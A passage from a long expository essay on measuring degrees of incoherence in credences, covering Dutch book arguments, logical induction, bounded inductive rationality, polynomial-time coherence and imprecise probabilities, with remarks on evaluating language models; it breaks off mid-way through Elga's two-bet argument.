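A lower degree of incoherence is worth having only if it brings some benefit. De Bona and Staffel identify something valuable about coherent credences and then find a distance such that moving closer to coherence brings more of it. If the benefit is safety from sure losses, the total correction is such a distance by definition, because it equals the largest loss an opponent can guarantee with stakes of at most 1 per bet.

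They had already applied the strategy to accuracy in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), showing that some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences, measuring distance in the way that matches the scoring rule. For a reasoner with 0.6 in "rain" and 0.5 in "no rain", the nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45. Moving even halfway there, to 0.575 and 0.475, lowers the reasoner's squared error from 0.410 to 0.406 if it rains and from 0.610 to 0.606 if it does not.

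Other repairs carry no such guarantee. Changing the credences to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them coherent, but the squared error rises from 0.61 to 0.72 if the day stays dry. In mathematics, a bad repair can be certain to increase the error. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in a theorem and 0.2 in its negation. If it lowers the credence in the theorem to 0.8 so that the two add up to 1, its squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.08 in every logically possible world. Reducing both credences by 0.05 would have lowered the error to 0.045, and the reasoner could have done this without knowing which statement was the theorem.

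Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts that a sure loss shows that credences are needlessly bad at guiding action, but doubts that the size of the loss shows how bad they are. He proposes using proper scores to measure both practical and epistemic value. If the two scores are similar enough, some movement towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. Konek's point seems right for ordinary decisions, which rarely resemble the bets that produce a sure loss. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a good estimate of the chance of rain, but their degree of incoherence would be the same if their credences in "rain" and "no rain" were swapped.

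### Updating incoherent credences

The usual rule for learning from evidence assumes that the reasoner starts out coherent. De Bona and Staffel ask how an incoherent reasoner should learn, using the example of two people, Jane and Clara. Both have a credence of 0.4 in "rain and wind", 0.4 in "rain without wind", 0.9 in "rain" and 0.1 in "no rain". An opponent can buy bets on the first two from either of them for a total of 0.80 and sell them a bet on "rain" for 0.90, so each faces a sure loss of 0.10. Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in wind if she learns that it is raining, and Clara plans to have 0.3.

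Both plans lead to coherent credences, but Jane's seems to fit better with giving rain the same chance with and without wind. De Bona and Staffel explain the difference by adding bets that take effect only if it rains, at the prices in each plan. With these bets, Jane's largest sure loss stays at 0.10, while Clara's rises to 0.23. De Bona and Staffel recommend plans that don't increase the largest sure loss, a condition they call tolerant conditionalization. In this example, any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 satisfies it.

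The ordinary ratio gives 0.4/0.9, or 4/9, which is just inside the range. If the credence in "no rain" were 0.2 instead of 0.1, only 0.5 would avoid increasing the loss, so following the ratio would increase it. For coherent reasoners, the condition agrees with the standard rule. De Bona and Staffel don't treat the condition as an obligation, because a reasoner that discovers the source of its incoherence should correct that mistake directly.

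Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that comparisons between incoherent reasoners can depend on chance. In his example, reasoners A and B spread their credence over the possible biases of a coin. The total should be 1, but B's total is about 3.14 and A's is infinite, so A is more incoherent. They toss the coin once and apply Bayes' rule without rescaling the results. B's total is then about 1.57 whichever way the coin lands. A's total is still infinite if it lands tails, but exactly 1 if it lands heads, which makes A perfectly coherent. Which of them is more coherent now depends on the toss, although neither reasons differently in the two cases.

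The example works only without rescaling, and a reasoner that follows tolerant conditionalization ends up coherent either way. Babic replies that rescaling would erase the incoherence the measure is supposed to track. He disputes the claim that less incoherent credences are more rational because they are more accurate, but he finds the argument from sure losses compelling. Evaluators should therefore compare systems over many sets of evidence.

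### Comparing reasoners

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of reasoners. Suppose three reasoners assess a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences that logic refutes, like the one Smithies imagined. The first gives every sentence a credence of 0.5. The second tosses a coin to choose a credence of 0 or 1 for each sentence, and gets half of them right. The third is certain about every sentence and wrong about only one.

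| Reasoner | Largest single correction | Total correction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every sentence | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| Coin-tosser, half right | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Certain, with one mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Measuring incoherence by the largest single correction gives the reasoner with one mistake the same score as the coin-tosser. De Bona and Staffel therefore prefer the total correction, since otherwise a credence of 0 in a single tautology would determine the whole score. But the total gives the same score to the coin-tosser and the reasoner who stays at 0.5.

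Scores also depend on which questions the evaluator asks. If an evaluator asks about only two of the three outcomes given a credence of 0.5, the degree is 0, and asking about the third raises it to 1/6. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding questions can never lower the degree. If a reasoner gives the same theorem a credence of 0.9 under ten different wordings, its largest correction is still 0.1, but its total correction grows from 0.1 to 1. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions.

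The degree of incoherence is harder to compute for open conjectures, because it depends on which worlds are possible. In 2025, an evaluator could say only that a credence of 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis had a degree of 0.1 if the axioms implied the hypothesis, 0.9 if they refuted it, and 0 if they left it open. Once a single mathematical statement is known to be true or false, the degree is the absolute difference between the credence and the truth value (1 or 0). This is not a proper score, so using it as a training penalty would encourage a system to exaggerate its confidence in mathematics, whereas squared error would not.

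## No lasting loss to an opponent with limited computing power

Hacking in 1967 and the philosopher Ellery Eells in 1990 asked for a condition weaker than de Finetti's, one that a reasoner without logical omniscience could meet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) made the condition precise by limiting the opponent to a bounded bettor, who may use only strategies that a computer can work out within a stated limit. The reasoner passes if no such bettor can win unlimited amounts of money from it while risking only a limited amount.

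### A market in mathematical statements

The theory describes a market that opens every day, forever. On day n the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is an ordinary bet on that sentence, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the published price.

Each day, a source of proofs adds theorems to a finite list. On day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this source to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database, which is roughly how Lean's library Mathlib grows.

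The opponents are computer programs called traders. On each day n, a trader produces a strategy, a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell given the prices so far, including that day's. The time this takes must be polynomial in n, meaning below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. Traders can therefore run for longer each day, but a calculation that needs 2ⁿ steps is too slow.

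A world is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on the list true. It may still violate theorems that nobody has proved. Worlds in which the Riemann hypothesis is false were plausible in this sense until the hypothesis was proved in November 2026. The idea resembles Hacking's, except that it uses a public record of proofs instead of one person's history of thinking.

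### What counts as exploitation

If a trader buys sᵢ(A) shares of sentence A on day i at the price Pᵢ(A), with a negative number for shares it sells, its net worth on day n in world w is the sum of

sᵢ(A) × (w(A) − Pᵢ(A))

over all sentences and all days up to n, where w(A) is 1 if A is true in w and 0 if not. Now take this number for every day and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the numbers have a floor but no ceiling. If no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, and the reasoner that sets them is a logical inductor.

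Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem joins the list on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50, and its shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so its net worth in those worlds is −9.50. From day 20 the theorem is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is 10 on day 20 and 500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −9.50 and grows without limit.

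By contrast, an opponent who bought one share in the Riemann hypothesis for 0.90 in 2025 made 0.10 but did not exploit anyone. That would have required the price to stay at 0.90 after the proof joined the list, so that the opponent could make another 0.10 every day.

A trader can exploit the market even with shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30 spends 5.00. Once "A or B" is on the list, the trader's shares are together worth at least 10.00 in every remaining world. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

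### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, and they construct one. The main difficulty is that the prices must allow for trades that depend on those same prices. A sentence can refer to its own price. Let X be "the price of X today is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, X is true and buyers profit, but if it is 0.50 or more, X is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would profit at any price.

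The theory therefore requires strategies to be continuous, so that a small change in prices causes only a small change in orders. If a continuous trader buys a sentence at one price and sells it at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between. For example, a trader that orders 0.6 − p shares at price p orders nothing at 0.60.

With many sentences, the program has to set all the prices together. One way to adjust them is to raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it can't gain in any world. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to limit the trader's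 gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ. The total gain over all days is therefore at most 1.

This handles only one trader, so the program combines all the traders into one firm. It lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit, and cuts off any program that overruns its limit, so the list includes every polynomial-time trader. The firm adds one trader each day and scales back any trade that could push the trader's losses past its budget. The program can't compute how large a budget each trader needs, so the firm runs a copy of each trader with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). Because the copies can't lose more than 2 in total, the firm would exploit the market if any trader did. But the program chooses its prices so that the firm can't gain more than 1, so no trader can exploit the market.

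### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of logical inductors from this one criterion, usually by describing a simple trader that would exploit any market without the property. For instance, the price of every sentence must settle. If a price kept moving between 0.40 and 0.50, a trader could keep buying at 0.40 and selling at 0.50 forever.

The prices are also coherent in the limit. If a theorem's price settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day. If A and B can't both be true but their limiting prices don't add up to the limiting price of "A or B", a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the other.

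A reasoner can easily get theorems right eventually by pricing every sentence at 0 until a proof appears and at 1 afterwards. A logical inductor also learns to anticipate proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but may take centuries to verify by running the program. Each of these sentences is a theorem, so the price of the nth one on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs take. The sum of the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also approaches 1, even while nobody can tell which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

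When traders can find no better pattern, prices approach long-run frequencies. Consider a sequence of claims that particular digits of pi are 7, with the digits so far out that no trader can compute the nth one by day n. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 if no selection rule available to the traders picks out an endless series of these claims with a different long-run frequency of truth. The price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 0.10. If it kept dropping below 0.09, a trader could buy a share each time, waiting for earlier claims to be settled to limit its risk, and would gain more than 0.01 per share on average. This standard therefore leads to Yuan's ten equal credences, provided that the digits really are this hard to predict.

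The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided is always strictly between 0 and 1. A trader with 1.00 to spend shows why it can't be 0. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than 1.00, but if the price sank to 0 it would collect an unlimited number of shares. No proof rules out the worlds where the sentence is true, so the trader's possible net worth would have no upper limit. The trader is never sure of a profit, but the criterion still forbids unlimited possible gains at limited risk. In this respect the criterion is closer to strict coherence than to de Finetti's standard.

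### No promise about any particular day

A logical inductor's prices come from a program, and no program is coherent about all of arithmetic, so the prices are incoherent every day. They can also be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets all its prices to 0 on day 23, because traders could make only a finite profit that day, however large. The same is true if someone ruins the prices on each of the first billion days.

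There is also no program that can work out in advance how long a theorem's price will take to settle near 1. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking its price after the named days. If the sentence was a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it was not, its limiting price would be below 1, so for some margin we would eventually see the price fall outside that margin after the named day. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

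No finite test can show whether a system meets the criterion. Suppose an evaluator records a system's prices for 1,000 days. A logical inductor could have produced that record, because it would still be a logical inductor if its first 1,000 days of prices were replaced with any others. A system that prices everything at 0 from day 1,001 onwards could also have produced the record, and that system fails the criterion. The theory also assumes a reasoner that has more computing time every day, unlike a language model with fixed weights and a fixed limit on its reasoning.

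Evaluators can still use the traders. One trader compares the prices of A and "not not A", buys the cheaper and sells the other. An evaluator could choose a set of such traders in advance, give each a budget of 1.00, run them for 1,000 rounds and report their winnings. Those winnings would not guarantee anything about later rounds.

Some familiar statistics can mislead over a finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of pi per block determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. A price of 0.50 is sensible for every sentence. But the block of 1,000 makes either at least 90% or at most 10% of the first 1,111 sentences true, so a sensible reasoner will look badly calibrated at that point.

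### Learning which advice to follow

Logical induction produces prices but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to a reasoner that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory compares the reasoner with a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward in each round.

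The reasoner must satisfy two conditions. First, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the reasoner estimates, the reasoner must justify rejecting it. To do so, it must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

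Suppose that round t offers a choice between a sure payment x, which may change from round to round, and a bet that pays the digit (0 or 1) at position 2ᵗ of pi's binary expansion. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The payment always matches the promise, so the reasoner can reject this hypothesis only finitely often and must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.50 on average, so testing improves this hypothesis's record and the reasoner must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same reasoning works for any other promise below 0.50. The reasoner's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.50, and the reasoner must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the bet when x is below 0.50 and the payment when x is above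 0.50, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such a reasoner by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more money than it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances ensure that each hypothesis can bid again. For example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances then add up without limit over time, although the total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards 0.

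The theory also handles a choice that a logically omniscient reasoner cannot make consistently. One option pays 0.50. The other pays 1 if the reasoner's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A reasoner that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other one. A reasoner that satisfies the two conditions learns to take the 0.50 in nearly every round.

More generally, if some easily identified option always guarantees a certain reward, the reasoner earns at least that much on average in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes to extract money. But the guarantee covers only the average, so it is weaker in one way than logical induction's guarantee. A reasoner that threw away 0.50 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose 500 in the first million rounds, and its total loss would grow without limit. Yet its average loss over those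 million rounds would be only 0.0005 per round, and would keep falling toward zero.

The theory doesn't require credences in related statements to be consistent with each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They also say that no theory can determine what odds we should accept on a single conjecture such as Goldbach's. Neither their standard nor logical induction determines whether 0.9 was a good probability to assign to the Riemann hypothesis in 2025.

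### Losses that a computer can prove quickly

One can also limit the opponent without an endless series of bets. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, describe a reasoner, Alice, who decides which gambles to accept. Classical coherence requires her to accept every gamble that can't lose, and to avoid accepting gambles that together must lose. With a finite list of worlds, she can check the payoffs one at a time. With infinitely many worlds, the check may be hard. Suppose the payoff depends on two unknown numbers, x and y:

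4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴

This polynomial equals (2x² + xy − 2y²)² + (y² + 2xy)², and squares are never negative, so Alice can safely accept the gamble. But deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial ever becomes negative is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP). Benavoli and colleagues therefore require her to accept a gamble as safe only if she can efficiently show that it is, for example by writing it as a sum of squares.

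Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, state the idea more generally. They choose a class of gambles that a computer can certify as safe in polynomial time. Alice is "P-coherent" if the gambles she accepts never combine into one that this method certifies as a loss. Under suitable conditions, a computer can check P-coherence in polynomial time too. Alice can be P-coherent and still face a sure loss if the method can't detect it.

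Oddly, this relaxation means that P-coherent prices may require negative weights on some worlds, whereas classically coherent prices always come from weights that are never negative. For example, prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 for three runners, of whom at most one can win, pass if the method can detect only losses that involve two runners at a time. Reproducing these prices requires weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 on the worlds in which each runner wins. The weights must add up to 1, so the world in which nobody wins gets −0.2. Checking two runners at a time doesn't reveal the problem. For instance, "neither of the first two wins" has a total weight of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, which seems acceptable.

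The method produces a "probability" of −0.2, which is neither a credence nor a frequency, because it can't recognise some of the gambles that must lose. Benavoli and colleagues argue that quantum theory is a system of this kind, which would explain its negative probabilities and other paradoxes. Andrews valued de Finetti's test because any set of answers that passes is consistent with some genuine probability distribution. A faster test may not give evaluators that guarantee.

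### Opponents who can combine only k statements

Dragonevskiy limits opponents by the number of statements, k, that they can combine in a set of bets. The check on pairs is the case k = 2, where an opponent can compare a statement with its negation, or the prices of one statement under two wordings. With k = 3, an opponent can also use simple rules of inference, such as deriving B from A and "if A then B".

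Dragonevskiy calls the main result a "ladder" theorem. It extends to small groups the link between profits and corrections that Andrews and Sarkar used for whole lists. The opponent's largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the largest correction that any permitted group needs to become coherent on its own. Suppose at most one of ten runners can win a race, and a model prices each runner's chance at 0.20:

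| Runners the opponent can combine | Sum of their prices | Largest guaranteed profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.100 |

Since checking full coherence is NP-complete, Dragonevskiy concludes that any bounded reasoner can be coherent only up to some level, and proposes defining a model's degree of understanding by that level, k, and the profit still available there. "Understanding" seems too strong a word, since the prices in the table pass at every level up to 5 even though they don't reflect the most basic fact about the race. The number of statements is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a child could add up all ten prices.

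Small checks limit how far errors can spread. Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning combines the previous conclusion with one other premise priced at 0.99 or more, and each new conclusion is priced at most 0.005 below the minimum its premises require. The price can then fall by at most 0.015 per step. If the first statement has a price of 0.99, the conclusion after ten steps must have a price of at least 0.84. After 66 steps, the guaranteed minimum is 0.

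This approach gives a definite score to a single finite list of prices, which logical induction does not. But it requires the evaluator to know how the statements are logically related, as Andrews's test does.

### Where to set the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely because it is mathematically convenient. For example, a trader can run one polynomial-time calculation after another and still stay within the limit. Their construction also works with stricter limits, such as n² steps, and the resulting reasoners are less capable but need less computing time.

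The polynomial limit describes real opponents poorly. It allows a strategy that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, which no computer could complete even on day 10, but excludes one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which is only 1,024 steps on day 10,000. Real opponents have particular machines and deadlines, so an evaluator needs to specify a computing budget or a list of permitted strategies. Evaluators with different budgets may then reach different verdicts on the same prices, and each verdict can be correct for its budget.

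The limit on opponents also affects how much computing power the reasoner needs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, a reasoner that meets their standard for all hypotheses computable within a given time limit can't run within that limit. The logical induction program likewise has to simulate the traders it guards against. These standards therefore can't require a reasoner to be safe from every rival with the same computing power.

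### Stronger opponents and weaker observers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Garrabrant and his colleagues developed their theory, argues in the essay *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that incoherent behaviour wastes resources. A strong and general process of optimization should already have removed any waste obvious enough for an observer weaker than the agent to find. That observer should therefore expect to find no incoherence in a highly optimized agent, even if a more powerful mind could find some.

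The argument applies only to behaviour that the optimization has reached. Training that never compares a model's answers to related questions puts no direct pressure on them to be consistent, however capable the model becomes at other tasks. If a weak evaluator finds no losing bets, the system may be coherent, or the evaluator may have been too weak to find them.

Conversely, if the opponent is stronger than the reasoner, its winnings may show only that the reasoner knows less. In Mahtani's example, Betty did nothing wrong when she lost a bet on a coin she couldn't see. In mathematics, limiting the opponent's computing power can similarly help distinguish losses that reveal a fault in the reasoner from losses that show only that it knows less.

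Suppose a reasoner sells bets on remote digits of pi, one digit per round. A correct bet pays 1.00, and the reasoner charges 0.08 for each even digit and 0.12 for each odd digit. One opponent has a much faster computer and can win forever by calculating each digit in advance and buying the right one. The reasoner could not have done the calculation in time, so these losses show only ignorance. Another opponent has noticed only that even and odd digits occur equally often. It buys all five even digits each round for 0.40 and collects 1.00 about half the time, for an average gain of 0.10. The reasoner had the same record of past digits and could have counted them too, so its continuing losses show that it has failed to learn.

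A trader can win once by luck, which is a good reason to require unlimited gains. Its program might happen to contain the right answer to an open problem. But the program has room for only finitely many such answers, and each stops being profitable once the proof has appeared and the price has adjusted.

An evaluator with an answer key is like the opponent with the faster computer. Using the key to win money from a language model shows that the model lacked the answers. To show that the model has failed to learn, the evaluator should use a strategy that needs no more information or computing power than the model had, such as one based only on the model's own prices and the answers already revealed to it.

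## Ranges of probability instead of single numbers

Almost all the standards so far require a reasoner to name one price at which it will both buy and sell a given bet. A reasoner that has little evidence, or suspects that its opponent knows more, may prefer to name two. The lower price is the most it will pay for the bet, and the upper price is the least it will sell it for. It declines to trade at any price in between.

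Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, starts with an urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest yellow. Anyone who knows this should pay up to 0.70 for a bet that the next marble is yellow. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023), in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, use an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. A third of its balls are red, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions, so the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Nothing in the evidence favours any number in that range over the others, including the 1/3 that many people would settle on. A lower price of 0 and an upper price of 2/3 express exactly what the reasoner knows.

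Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives two reasons for using ranges. A reasoner may lack information, as with Ellsberg's urn, or it may be unable to work out its own probability exactly, for example because it has limited computing power. The theory Miranda surveys comes mainly from a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley, who built on work by Cedric Smith in 1961 and Peter Williams in 1975.

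### Two criteria in place of one

Selling a bet on A for 0.70 has the same result as buying a bet on "not A" for 0.30, whether or not A is true. The upper price of A is therefore 1 minus the lower price of "not A", so a list of lower prices is enough to describe all the ranges.

A reasoner meets Walley's weaker criterion, avoiding sure loss, if no set of bets bought at its lower prices loses money in every world. Lower prices of 0.6 on A and 0.5 on "not A" fail, because the two bets cost 1.10 and pay 1.00. Lower prices of 0.5 and 0.4 pass. They would fail as single prices, because an opponent could buy both bets for 0.90 and collect 1.00. But the reasoner sells only at its upper prices, 0.6 and 0.5, so the opponent would have to pay 1.10 for the pair.

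Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that the lower prices are 0.3 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.5 on "A or B". No set of purchases at these prices loses in every world. But the bets on A and B together pay what the bet on "A or B" pays, so the reasoner will pay 0.60 for this payout as two bets but refuse to pay 0.55 for it as one. Walley's stronger criterion, full coherence, rules this out by requiring each lower price to be at least as high as the reasoner's other lower prices commit it to paying for the same payout.

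Natural extension is Walley's method of repair. It raises each lower price to the highest value that follows from the others, and it also prices bets that the reasoner has not considered:

| Statement | Stated lower price | Lower price after natural extension | Upper price after natural extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "A or B" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Neither | none | 0 | 0.4 |

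The method needs starting prices that avoid sure loss. Otherwise, the formula gives an infinite price for every bet.

The theory also covers gambles with more than two payouts. In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant called Jack draws a ball from an urn and can buy tickets that pay according to its colour:

| Ticket | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €10,000 | €5,000 | €0 |
| Second | €0 | €5,000 | €9,000 |
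| Third | €2,000 | €3,000 | €4,000 |

If Jack will pay €5,000 for the first ticket and €5,500 for the second, he can spend €10,500 on a pair that never pays more than €10,000. If he lowers the second price to €4,000, he avoids a sure loss, and natural extension then commits him to paying €2,800 for the third ticket, but no more. He already accepts buying a fifth share of the second ticket for €800, which would lose €800 on green, gain €200 on red and gain €1,000 on black. Buying the third ticket for €2,800 is at least as good whatever the colour, because it would give the same results on green and red and gain €1,200 on black.

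A reasoner that avoids sure loss is also coherent if every lower price equals the corresponding upper price. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) attributes this theorem to Walley, and it explains why de Finetti needed only one criterion.

### Sets of probabilities

A reasoner can also get its ranges from a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. The lower price of a bet is its lowest expected payout across the set, and the upper price is the highest. Seidenfeld and colleagues credit Smith with proving that no opponent can guarantee a profit against ranges of this kind.

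Lower prices avoid sure loss if, under at least one distribution, every bet's expected payout is at least its price. They are fully coherent if each price also equals the lowest expected payout among all such distributions. Any distribution that assigns at least 0.3 to each of A and B must assign at least 0.6 to "A or B", so the price of 0.5 was too low.

A set of distributions can contain information that the ranges for single statements leave out. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and green each have a range of 0 to 2/3, but every distribution in the set gives "blue or green" exactly 2/3. The reasoner will therefore pay nothing for a bet on blue or a bet on green alone, but up to 2/3 of the prize for the two bets together. The additive rule would forbid this if each bet had a single price.

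### Bets that can lose but cannot gain

A reasoner with a lower price of 0.30 will buy the bet at any price below 0.30. Walley's theory does not specify whether the reasoner will buy at exactly 0.30, and this affects whether the reasoner is vulnerable to a weak Dutch book.

One can settle the matter by listing the gambles a reasoner accepts, instead of its prices. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) traces these "sets of desirable gambles" to Smith, Williams and Walley, and recommends them to AI researchers partly because they suit experts who can offer only a few judgements. The reasoner must accept every gamble on which it can gain but cannot lose. It must also accept sums and positive multiples of the gambles it accepts. It must never accept a gamble on which it can lose but cannot gain, a rule that *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) calls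 avoiding partial loss.

The earlier reasoner that gives snow a probability of 0 has lower and upper prices of 0 for snow, as it would for an impossible event. But the list of gambles still distinguishes snow from an impossible event, because the reasoner must accept a free bet on snow and must not give one away. The list also works for the infinitely fine dart, where strict coherence for single prices broke down.

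Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017), in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*, examine reasoners that trade at exactly their lower prices. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win, and the lower prices are 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Both bets together cost 1.00, which the reasoner gets back if either runner wins and loses if the third does. But these prices leave no range, since a lower price of 0.4 on the second runner means the upper price on the first can be at most 0.6. Corsato and colleagues prove that fully coherent prices always behave like single prices on the bets that make up a weak Dutch book. A reasoner is safe if it has a gap between its lower and upper prices on even one of the bets it buys. Some distribution in its set then gives that bet an expected payout above its price, so the purchases together have a positive expected gain and must make money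 in at least one outcome.

Their own strict standard for ranges is more demanding. Like the test for full coherence, it includes one sale at the reasoner's lower price, and it requires a lower price above 0 on every possible event. This excludes the range from 0 to 1, which is the natural way to express total ignorance. If "rain" and "rain and heat" both have that range, the test has the reasoner buy "rain and heat" for 0 and sell "rain" for 0, which loses money on a cool, wet day. *Weak Dutch Books versus Strict Consistency*, a summary of the results, adds that the reasoner's upper probability of such a loss can be as high as 1. This objection to the range seems weak, because a reasoner with an upper price of 1 would never sell "rain" for 0.

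### A range for a theorem

Ranges handle Ellsberg's urn well, but they help less when a reasoner has limited computing power. Consider a reasoner that gives a sentence a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and trades a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. It loses 0.40 in every world if it sells the bet for 0.60 and the sentence is a theorem, or if it buys the bet for 0.40 and the axioms refute the sentence.

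| Range | Guaranteed loss if the sentence is a theorem | Guaranteed loss if the axioms refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 to 1 | none | 0.85 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.80 | none |
| 0 to 1 | none | none |

A range avoids sure loss only if it includes the sentence's truth value. A reasoner that cannot tell whether a sentence is a theorem or a contradiction can be sure of meeting this condition only with the range from 0 to 1. Full coherence, the stronger criterion, rules out that range for a theorem. Buying a bet that pays 1 if a theorem is true for 0.99 is a sure gain, and Walley's theory requires a reasoner to accept sure gains, so the lower price must be exactly 1. Full coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, as de Finetti's criterion does.

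A program can meet the weaker criterion, although no program can be coherent about all of arithmetic. It can search for proofs for an hour, assign probability 1 to what it has proved and 0 to what it has refuted, and give everything else a range of 0 to 1. If the axioms are consistent, it never faces a sure loss, but it does miss opportunities. It would not pay 0.01 for a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, or any other digit, although a reasoner with Yuan's ten equal credences would expect to gain 0.09 from that bet.

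Ranges alone do not answer Savage's question about a remote digit of pi, because the digit is the same in every world and so every distribution in a set gives it the same probabilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues treat two-price betting as one way to relax de Finetti's theory, but for mathematics they use another, the degree of incoherence.

Ranges do better when the unknown is a quantity. In the example of random points in a circle, a statistician who knows pi only as far as 3.14159 wants the value of 2/π. She cannot tell whether 0.63662 is too high, but she can work out that the value lies between 0.636618 and 0.636621. If she uses these as her buying and selling prices for a ticket that pays exactly 2/π, she avoids a sure loss and still makes an informative claim. A ticket on a conjecture pays either 0 or 1, so no partial calculation can confine its value to a narrow range.

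Ranges are also more useful when combined with Hacking's worlds, the ones a reasoner has not ruled out. In the earlier example of A, B and C, natural extension gives the range of credences in C that are coherent at each stage. Each range is fully coherent for the worlds still open at that stage, and the range narrows as the reasoner thinks.

### Elga's two bets

A reasoner with wide probability ranges seems to risk only missed opportunities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that missing some opportunities is itself irrational.

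In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is tempting to give the claim that the next object will be toothpaste a range such as 10% to 80%. Suppose a reasoner has that range for some claim H, and learns that it will receive an offer of a bet against H, followed at once by an offer of a bet on H:

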